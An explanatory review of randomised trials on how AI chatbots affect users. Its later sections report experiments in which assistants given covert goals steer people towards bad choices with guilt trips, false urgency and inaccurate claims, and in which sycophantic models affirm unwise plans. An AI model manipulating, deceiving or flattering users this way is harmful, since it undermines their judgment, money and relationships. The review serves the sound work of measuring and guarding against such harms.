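# Controlled, consented human trials for detecting harm to users of AI systems

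## What a controlled exposure trial is and which harms it looks for

A controlled exposure trial is an experiment in which researchers expose consenting volunteers to something that might harm them, randomly assign how much each person receives, and record what changes. Medical researchers have long used the method to study drugs, infections and air pollutants. In 2025 and 2026, groups at universities, AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, applied it to chatbots. They varied how warm, persuasive or available the AI was and measured the moods, beliefs and social lives of the people who talked to it.

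The method exists because comparing heavy and light chatbot users gives ambiguous evidence of harm. Heavy users are often lonelier. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Those who talked for longer ended the month lonelier and saw less of other people. The chatbot may have caused this, but loneliness may also lead people to talk for longer, or a divorce or a run of night shifts may cause both the loneliness and the long chats. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened in their lives during the month.

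Surveying the same people repeatedly helps a little, because it shows the order of events. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. A rise in chatbot use predicted a rise in loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they found only the reverse effect, in which people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, argue that observational studies like this cannot separate the effects of AI from existing differences between its users.

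### Random assignment and its companions

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms, and each arm gets a different treatment. If they randomly assign people to a warm chatbot or a cool one, the lonely, the divorced and the night workers end up in both arms in roughly equal numbers, as do people with traits that nobody thought to measure. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, write that the most important advantage of randomising is usually that it removes selection bias, meaning systematic differences in who is assigned to each arm. Random assignment also lets statisticians calculate how often luck alone would produce a difference as large as the one they see. Simple randomisation usually gives comparable arms when there are several hundred participants,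 but with fewer than about 200, researchers may have to add rules that force a balance.

Randomisation supports causal conclusions only about the conditions that were randomly assigned. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the form of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and the kind of conversation, so differences between those arms are evidence of cause. Participants chose how long they talked, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. The link between minutes and loneliness is therefore only a correlation, even though the trial was randomised.

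People in a control arm don't receive the thing being tested, so their results show what would have happened without it. Fang and colleagues had no chatbot-free arm. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across their arms over four weeks, but they acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial in which some participants talked to a companion chatbot every day while the controls played word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness. The question a trial answers also depends on what the controls do instead. In Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the controls read information cards that were themselves slanted towards one choice, so a larger shift among people who talked to the AI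 would suggest that the conversation had an effect beyond that of one-sided information.

Researchers also take a baseline measurement before the exposure begins, so they can check that the arms started out alike and adjust for each person's starting point. This matters because people differ from one another far more than a month of chatting changes them. In Fang and colleagues' data, a participant who began one point lonelier than another finished, on average, 0.88 of a point lonelier. The same team took its baseline for emotional dependence too late, after a week of use, so it included any dependence that arose during that week.

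Preregistration means publishing the planned outcomes and analyses before the trial starts. A researcher who measures twenty unrelated things, and accepts any result that luck would produce less than 5% of the time, has a 64% chance of at least one false positive even if the AI has no effect. The researcher could then report that result and omit the rest. Hopewell and colleagues report evidence that registration deters this, and recommend registering before any participant is assigned.

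### Dose and exposure

Dose is the strength of a behaviour, such as how warm the model is or how much it flatters. Exposure is how often and for how long a person encounters that behaviour. There is no reason to expect one conversation with an extravagantly flattering chatbot to have the same effect as two years of daily conversations with a mildly flattering one.

How long people have used AI and how much they use it each day can also have different effects. Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks and compared them with users who gave them up for a day. The longer break reduced loneliness more among people with older accounts, but its effect did not detectably vary with their usual minutes of use per day. Account age was not randomly assigned, so this result only hints at an effect of long-term use.

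A dose-response curve shows how the size of an effect changes with the dose. The invented figures below show how many points a harm score rises at each of five strengths of a behaviour.

| Shape of the curve | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Peak and fall | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

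A trial that compared only strengths 0 and 4 would show 8 points of harm on both the steady rise and the threshold curve, so it couldn't distinguish them, and it would show no harm on the peaked curve. A cautious trial that stopped at strength 2 would miss the threshold harm. Peaks do occur. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that attachment was greatest when a model acted as if it were building a personal bond, but only moderately, while belief that AI is truly conscious rose in a straight line.

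Evidence that an exposure causes a harm is stronger when the harm rises with the amount of exposure, because any other cause would have to rise with it too. In *The environment and disease* (1965), the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed this among nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal. He argued that any other environmental cause of lung cancer would have to track the amount people smoked so closely that it should be easy to detect. This reasoning applies poorly to surveys of chatbot users, because the loneliest people may simply talk to chatbots the most. Assigning the amount of use at random removes this objection.

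An exposure can cause harm even when no gradient appears. The effect may already be at its maximum at the lowest dose tested, it may begin only above the highest, or the tested doses may lie on either side of a peak. *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, a later review of Hill's viewpoints, points out that he never meant them as "hard and fast rules".

### The harms, and what stands in for them

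Dependence is a continued or growing desire to use an AI even though using it brings less pleasure or benefit, or does harm. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two normally go together, so it is worrying when a person wants more of something they enjoy less. It would be unethical for researchers to wait until someone lost a job or a marriage because of a chatbot, so they rely on proxy outcomes, which they can measure during the trial in place of later or graver harms. Fang and colleagues used one questionnaire about distress at being separated from the chatbot and another about compulsive use. Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how sad they were that the conversations had ended, and at the end of the study let them spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Neither sadness nor a goodbye is a disorder, since people also feel sad at parting from friends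 who are good for them, and say goodbye to them.

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, including by sound argument. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation wrongs its target even when it fails, which they call process harm. They call it outcome harm when the person changes their mind or behaviour to their own detriment. As a proxy for process harm, they measure how often the model uses manipulative cues. For outcome harm, they measure how far people move on a belief scale from 0 to 100 and whether they will then commit themselves or their money. These outcome measures do not distinguish changes caused by tricks from those caused by good reasons, so the team calls the result persuasive rather than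 manipulative efficacy.

Displacement of human contact happens when AI takes the place of other people. Zhao and colleagues describe a direct route, in which someone asks a chatbot what they would have asked a colleague, and an incidental one, in which AI takes over a task that used to bring people together. They also note that an assistant that saves time may leave people more of it for friends. The proxies are loneliness scores, the number of people someone meets and the hours they spend socialising. People can feel lonely without being isolated, and vice versa, so both are worth measuring. Fang and colleagues cite an increase of nearly 30% in mortality risk associated with chronic loneliness. Inferring such a risk from a small change on a four-week questionnaire requires assuming that the change lasts, that it grows or was large enough to begin with, and that loneliness itself causes the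 higher mortality.

In all of these cases, the person at risk is the one using the AI. Some trials instead test whether AI helps a user harm others, for instance by giving novices a chatbot and seeing whether they get further with dangerous laboratory work. Those trials address a separate question, since the danger is that the participant succeeds.

Since researchers expose people to these risks on purpose, an ethics committee reviews the plan first. Among other things, it considers whether the study stays within minimal risk, the legal category for research no riskier than daily life or routine examinations. Participants give informed consent, which means they agree voluntarily after learning the purpose, procedures and risks. Kirk and colleagues also gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the team. Fully informed consent is harder to obtain when the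 test depends on people not knowing what the AI is trying to do. The chatbots of Akbulut and colleagues pursued a covert goal, so a full explanation had to wait for the debriefing, in which researchers tell participants what they did and why, and correct any false impression. The debriefing consisted of a video, a text and a compulsory quiz to check understanding. Ethics also limit what the trials can observe, because the team considers it indefensible to induce real harm in an experiment and therefore looks for milder signs of it.

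### How to read the results

Suppose a trial assigns 100 people to an ordinary chatbot and 100 to a very warm one. After a month, 20 people in the first group and 25 in the second score above a cut-off for compulsive use. The difference in risk is 5 percentage points. The number needed to harm is one divided by that difference, 1 / 0.05 = 20, so one more person scores above the cut-off for every 20 who get the warm chatbot instead of the ordinary one. This figure applies only to this comparison over one month.

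In relative terms, the warm chatbot raised the risk by a quarter. A rise from 4 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 is also an increase of a quarter, but its number needed to harm is 1,000. Hopewell and colleagues ask authors to report both the absolute and the relative figure for yes-or-no outcomes like this one.

Chance could easily have moved a few people across the line in either arm. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the trial many times, 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true difference. Here the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or about 0.059. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the result, from about −7 to +17 percentage points. The warm chatbot might therefore be harming as many as one user in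 six or protecting as many as one in fifteen. With 2,000 people in each arm and the same percentages, the interval narrows to between 2.4 and 7.6 points, which corresponds to a number needed to harm between 13 and 41.

To compare outcomes scored on different scales, researchers use the standardised effect, d, which is the difference between the average scores of two arms divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. Loneliness in the sample of Fang and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 4, so a d of 0.1 would be a shift of about 0.08 of a point. If scores follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the lonelier arm would then be lonelier than a random person from the other arm 53% of the time, against 50% if the AI had no effect. Because d compares averages, a d of 0.1 could mean either that everyone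 became a tenth of a standard deviation lonelier, or that one person in twenty became two standard deviations lonelier and nobody else changed.

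## Experiments on persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is the quickest to test of the harms described above. A chatbot can change someone's stated opinion within 15 minutes, so researchers can run trials with thousands of people without keeping them enrolled for a month. As a result, they have measured the effect of a single conversation fairly well but know much less about the effect of many conversations.

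### The standard design

Most of these trials follow the same steps. A participant rates their agreement with a statement, for example about a government policy, from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to an arm. In the treatment arm, participants exchange messages with an AI instructed to argue for a particular side. In the control arm, they chat with an AI about something neutral, read information or do nothing. All participants then rate the statement again. Some teams ask them for a third rating weeks or months later.

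The effect is the difference between the arms' final ratings, usually adjusted for each person's starting rating. Suppose both arms start at an average of 50, and the treatment arm ends at 64 and the control arm at 51. The AI's effect is 13 percentage points rather than 14, because the control arm rose by one point without hearing any argument.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to see and respond accordingly. Comparing two persuaders is less prone to this bias, because both argue for the same thing. A control group that has a neutral chat doesn't remove the bias, since its participants have no argument to agree with.

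### What makes a conversation persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three trials in which 76,977 UK adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI. Conversations shifted people's views more than a 200-word message by the same model did, by 2.94 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. Some of this advantage may come from the extra time people spent on the subject, since the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and reading 200 words takes about one.

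The team also randomly varied how the AI argued. When instructed to use facts and evidence, the AI shifted participants' views by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when instructed only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, was less persuasive than the instruction simply to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

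A ten-point shift is hard to judge without knowing how large a shift a human persuader could produce in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison. The study, first posted in June 2026 by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 56 debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

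| Persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points overall. The last row compares it with the coached debaters in their own trial, where the AI moved people by slightly more than that. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

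One arm of the study in effect tested whether the AI's advantage depended on the length and speed of its replies. Without restrictions, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the restricted arm, the researchers held the AI to an average of 55 words and 92 seconds per reply. Its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants stayed for as many turns as they did with the unrestricted AI, so early departures don't explain the smaller lead. The number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

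The team concludes that the AI persuades by making many claims. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their views. That figure is a correlation between averages, and debaters differ from online workers in other ways besides the number of claims they make. The restricted arm is better evidence because it used the same models and issues, and participants were randomly assigned to it. But it changed length and speed together. Participants also enjoyed the restricted AI less and felt less understood by it, although their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as far.

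The trial tested only two doses, too few to determine the shape of the dose-response curve. The team's analysis relates persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims. If that is right, each tripling adds about the same amount of persuasion, so going from 12 claims to 37 adds about as much as going from 4 to 12, and each additional claim adds less than the one before. A trial with four or five reply lengths could check this.

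Whether the claims were true made little difference to persuasion. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at spotting errors. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the participant's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. An AI that tries only to inform may therefore mislead people, and a rating scale will record the same 13 points whether it informs or misleads them.

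These trials measured opinions, and people can change an opinion without acting on it. In a further trial, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity increased it by 6.6 pence. Because only £1 was at stake, the result is weak evidence about decisions such as choosing a mortgage or voting, but it shows that the AI can change what people do as well as the opinions they report.

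### Hidden goals and manipulative tactics

The AI in the political trials argued openly for its position. Manipulation often involves a hidden aim, and *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that had one. The 233 participants role-played choosing a product, such as a fitness tracker, or deciding how to handle an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. Each scenario had one good option and three bad ones. Participants rated all four before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an assistant based on GPT-4o.

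One experiment used three versions of an AI assistant. The neutral version tried to help the participant. The manipulative version was told it would earn 100 points for steering the participant to a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option, and none for the good one. The third version had the same incentive and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

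In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a bad option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral assistant and 42.3% with the manipulative one. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of techniques made no detectable difference (41.5%). In the product scenarios, people switched to a bad option about 60% of the time with both manipulative versions. The neutral assistant's rate there is given as 28.3% in the paper's results and 35.8% in its abstract, but the gap is large with either figure. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful.

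These percentages are limited evidence of how people would behave outside the experiment. Participants were choosing for an imaginary person, so a bad choice had no consequences for them, and they had less reason to resist than someone spending their own money. The team also excluded people with reported mental or physical health conditions. The exclusion protected them, but it left out people who may be among the most easily harmed.

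Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with some money at stake. The 10,101 participants were in the US, the UK and India, and the studies covered public policy, finance and health. In both AI arms, the researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as getting the participant to prefer the riskier of two investment funds. They also instructed it to use manipulative tactics in the explicit steering arm, and not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation in the non-explicit steering arm. The control group read the one-sided information cards described in the previous section.

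After the conversation, participants could act on their new view. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a smaller bonus on the investment plan they had just made, supposedly with a chance to double or halve it. In the health studies, they could consult a health adviser and swap part of their bonus for a short course of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, as they explained in the debriefing, but the choices were still meaningful because participants believed they were giving up real money.

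| Subject | Beliefs, compared with the cards | Actions, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Both AI arms strengthened and reversed more beliefs | More people staked their bonus in both AI arms; no clear difference in requests for an adviser |
| Public policy | Both AI arms strengthened and reversed more beliefs | More people signed petitions in both AI arms; no clear difference in donations |
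| Health | Explicit steering reversed more beliefs; non-explicit steering strengthened fewer | No clear difference |

The weak result for health doesn't show that people are safe from medical manipulation. The cards in those studies were written as reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, so the AI was compared against a stronger baseline. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its script.

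People in India also responded differently from people in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to commit themselves and their money on health and policy, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. Because these comparisons pooled the trial arms, they don't show whether the AI had a larger or smaller effect on Indian participants than the cards did. They are still a good reason not to assume that results from British or American volunteers hold everywhere.

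Comparing the two kinds of steering also tests whether more manipulation has more effect. Another AI model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two arms didn't differ detectably in how many people changed their minds or signed a petition. In finance, explicit steering did better on one of four measures. Sabour and colleagues' list of techniques likewise added no detectable effect, so in both projects most of the effect came from the hidden goal.

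Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed, while those in which it disparaged other groups or made the participant doubt their surroundings were more likely to. The team corrected these correlations after finding an error in how it had filtered the data. The experiment did not randomly assign these cues, and the model may have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting. In that case guilt would look ineffective even if it helped a little. Developers therefore can't replace a trial with people by counting manipulative phrases in transcripts, though the count is still useful as a proxy for process harm.

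### Using the results to judge a model

Google DeepMind uses trials of this kind when it decides whether to release a model. In September 2025, the company added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. A model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough that it could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale.

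Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a trial with 610 people in the UK, of whom 421 talked to an AI instructed to persuade them and 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures. It used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but didn't change significantly more minds, and the company concluded that the model was not near the threshold. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) also reports these findings. Akbulut and colleagues published the nine studies four months later, with a fuller account of the method.

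A trial of 610 people can easily miss a modest difference between two models. The bigger problem is that participants risked only a few pounds, so someone has to judge what their behaviour implies about the severe harm that the threshold concerns. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the research, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. She adds that the company is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

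### How long the change lasts

In their 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted some participants after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o on their views remained. The participants had therefore not just been polite to the researchers and returned to their old views the same evening.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up the 2026 study by surveying 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 people who had discussed policy, between five and ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so about 14% of the change remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The follow-up wasn't preregistered, and about a third of the participants didn't return, but the AI's effect remained larger than the humans'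 in several checks for bias from the missing people.

The two studies used different models on different issues, so a curve joining their results, from 100% at the start to 40% at one month and 14% at ten months, would not describe any actual group of people.

About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the team gave participants another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants donated. The estimated difference between the two was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, which excludes a lead as large as the original 14.7 pence.

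This fading is reassuring for some harms, since someone whose opinion of a tax returns to where it started has probably lost little. But a brief influence can do permanent damage if the person acts on it before it fades. The charity kept the money that people gave on the first day, even after their urge to give had passed, and a vote or a bad investment can't be taken back either.

### What fading implies for daily users

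People who use a chatbot every day may encounter the same influence again before its earlier effect has faded, so the effects can accumulate. Suppose each day's conversation shifts a belief by 2 points, and a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next day. After many days, the total shift approaches 2 + 2r + 2r² + …, which equals 2 / (1 − r). The total levels off at 4 points if half the shift survives each night, and at 40 points if 95% survives.

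These figures are invented, but they show that the answer depends heavily on how much of the shift remains after one day. Both recontacts came far too late to measure this. Estimating it from the one-month figure would require assuming that the shift fades at a steady rate, but people may forget most of an argument in the first few days.

The model also assumes that every conversation is equally persuasive. People who already agree can shift less, and they may tire of an argument or start to distrust whoever keeps making it. They will also hear other views between conversations. But they may come to trust an assistant they have used for a year and listen to it more. Most chatbots don't argue for one policy every day, so the main worry is a steady slant, such as a commercial bias or a habit of telling users that their partner is in the wrong.

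If an AI's persuasive influence lasts only with repeated exposure, it should fade in people who stop using the AI. Dependence, or anything else that keeps people using the AI, would then also prolong its influence.

There is little evidence on the effects of repeated conversations. Participants in the 2026 policy trials had an average of about four conversations, but each conversation within a trial concerned a different issue, so the trials show little about repeated pressure on one belief. Sabour and colleagues saw a slight tendency for people to make more bad choices as they worked through the three emotional scenarios, but this could easily have been chance (P = 0.06). In their latest paper, Hackenburg and colleagues call for tests of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

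The closest dataset comes from *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), an Italian study in which 770 adults talked to an AI once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed the same subject every week: climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four models for all four weeks. Each conversation lasted ten turns. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how far the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a relevant charity.

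This design can show whether one model changes people more than another, and whether the same person reports less change in week four than in week one. Everyone who stayed in the study had four conversations, so it can't show how the effect of four compares with that of one or none. A drop in conviction over the month might come from the AI, from the news or from answering the same questions every week. The opinion question records only how much people think they changed, not in which direction. The models were instructed to point out fallacies in whatever the participant argued, not to persuade anyone of a fixed position.

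Dropout may also have biased the results. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four weeks, and the team kept the 770 whose data passed its checks. People who found the conversations irritating or upsetting may have been more likely to leave. If unpersuaded people dropped out more often with one model than with the others, that model would look more persuasive among those who remained, and random assignment at the start wouldn't correct for that.

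A direct test of repeated exposure would randomly assign people to have one, five or thirty conversations with an AI that always favors the same side, and include a control group that discusses a neutral topic just as often. It would need to measure everyone's beliefs at the same intervals after their last conversation, including the next day and a year later.

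## Trials that assign people to weeks of chatbot use

Dependence and the displacement of human contact take longer to appear than a change of opinion, so researchers looking for them have to keep participants talking to a chatbot for days or weeks. Four trials from 2025 and 2026 lasted between five days and four weeks. In most of their arms, researchers randomly assigned the kind of AI that people talked to. None of the trials randomly assigned some people to light use and others to heavy use, which limits what they can show about heavy use.

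### Text, voice and topic

The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues had the most arms. The researchers paired text and each of the two voices with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal), which made nine groups of about 109 people. To find the effect of voice, for example, they could still compare everyone who typed with everyone who spoke, because random assignment gave both groups about the same mix of conversations.

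The team measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. The paper's October 2025 revision reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. But the team found that both the AI and the participants behaved differently from one condition to another in their conversations, which ran to more than 300,000 messages. With about 327 people using each mode, the trial would probably have detected a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two modes, but it could have missed one of 0.1.

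The abstract of the paper's first version, from March 2025, reported that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. It also linked personal conversations to slightly more loneliness and less dependence. The revised abstract leaves these claims out. Both versions report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever arm they were assigned to.

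The revised account is safer to rely on. Comparing voice with text among heavy users loses the protection of random assignment, because people decided how much to talk after learning which chatbot they had. If the voice chatbot was especially good at keeping lonely people talking, its heavy users would be lonelier than the heavy users of text even if neither chatbot affected anyone's loneliness. The trial also made so many comparisons that some findings could arise by chance. Comparing each voice with text, and each kind of topic with open-ended conversation, on four outcomes requires at least 16 tests.

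### When people choose their own dose

Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the link between heavy use and worse outcomes does not establish that heavy use caused them. Events during the month can both increase a person's use and worsen their outcomes, which can produce such a link even among people who started out equally lonely.

Suppose 1,000 equally lonely people join a trial of a chatbot that has no effect on anyone. During the month, 100 of them go through something painful, such as a breakup, which raises their loneliness by 0.6 points. Eighty of them become heavy users, compared with 120 of the other 900.

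| Group | Had a painful month | Had an ordinary month | Average rise in loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 heavy users | 80 | 120 | 0.24 |
| 800 light users | 20 | 780 | 0.015 |

The heavy users end the month more than a fifth of a point lonelier than the light users, although the chatbot had no effect and everyone started from the same score. Letting people choose how much they use the chatbot can also hide a real harm. If people notice that the chatbot makes them feel worse and cut down, they join the light users and make light use look as bad as heavy use.

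More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion paper from OpenAI and MIT, reports the trial alongside a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and three months of records from about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode. Intensive use was again associated with signs of dependence and less socialising, but these users had also chosen how much to use the chatbot.

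A trial could randomise the amount of use by asking some people to talk to a chatbot for 5 minutes a day and others for 30. Some would ignore the request, but the researchers would still have to compare everyone asked for 30 minutes with everyone asked for 5, because regrouping people by how long they actually talked would reintroduce self-selection. Suppose the 30-minute group averaged 20 minutes, the 5-minute group averaged 6, and the groups finished 0.07 of a point apart in loneliness. Dividing 0.07 by the 14-minute difference gives 0.005 of a point for each extra daily minute. This assumes that the request affected loneliness only by changing how long people talked, and not, say, by making them resent the study.

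Even this trial would measure something different from heavy use in ordinary life. A person who talks for half an hour because a researcher is paying them may be harmed less than someone who meant to stop after five minutes and couldn't. Loss of control is part of what makes dependence harmful, and it is hard to observe when a researcher sets how much people use the chatbot. Recording how much people choose to use a chatbot is therefore still useful, because it gives evidence of who ends up using one heavily.

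### A companion chatbot against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano of Princeton University randomly assigned 183 people to use Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The word-game group was a control group that used no AI, which the trial by Fang and colleagues lacked. Participants filled in four surveys, gave two recorded interviews and received $110 for completing the study. The researchers monitored whether people did their daily task.

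Both groups spent a few minutes a day with words on a screen and answered the same questions, so if a survey about friendship prompts people to ring their friends, it will do so in both groups. But the games may have effects of their own. If Replika and the games cheered people up equally, the trial would show no difference, even if people who did neither would have felt worse.

As with loneliness, the two groups didn't differ significantly in social health, which the researchers measured with 18 questions about things like belonging to a community. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial would usually miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. It would also have little chance of revealing a harm that affects one user in fifty, since it would affect only about two people in the chatbot group.

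Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a pattern within the chatbot group. People with a stronger desire for company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a larger impact on their social lives, for better or worse. Participants rated how far Replika had helped or harmed their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends, but the researchers counted only the distance from the neutral midpoint. Someone who reported the most harm the scale allowed would get the same score as someone who reported the most benefit.

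The pattern therefore doesn't show that humanlike chatbots damage relationships. Everyone in the group used the same app, so the trial didn't randomly assign how humanlike it seemed. People who readily see a mind in a chatbot may also report large effects from anything they try.

Four weeks after the trial, the researchers checked how much each group was still using its chatbot or games. Continued use without pay is more direct evidence of a habit than a questionnaire about attachment, although people also keep using things they enjoy. The researchers had predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games. A small trial can easily miss a real difference, so supporting this prediction would require a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any difference large enough to be a concern.

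### Three weeks of affirmation

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to affirm the user's views or actions whether or not this is warranted. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of it, carried out between January and April 2026. The longest was a three-week trial of 1,364 US adults, recruited to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity.

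The researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI. Participants in the AI arms were assigned 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each, and 84.3% completed all 12. They discussed situations in which they were considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do the most harm. All three versions used the same model, GPT-4o. Because language models tend to flatter by default, the researchers added a second step in the neutral arm that removed any affirming language from the replies. The trial therefore compared strong sycophancy with almost none, and neither is quite what ordinary chatbots provide.

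| Outcome | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI | Size of difference (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | Weaker by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | Lower (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale) | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference | 0.08 |
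| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable difference | 0.06 |

If the four arms were about equal in size, each of these figures has a margin of error of roughly ±0.15, so the true effect on satisfaction could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.35. If the effect is 0.20, a randomly chosen user of the neutral AI would be more satisfied with their social life than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic AI about 56% of the time.

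The team preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, separate from the trial's four primary outcomes. Of those four, only the preference for advice from people differed clearly between the two arms. The satisfaction result is therefore a good reason to run another trial but a weaker basis for a firm conclusion.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophantic AI changed how people perceived their social lives but not how they behaved, because the time they spent with others didn't fall detectably. However, the margin of error allows for a change in that time of up to about 0.18 standard deviations, almost as large as the estimated change in satisfaction. People may also have seen their friends just as often but confided in them less, which a measure of hours wouldn't show.

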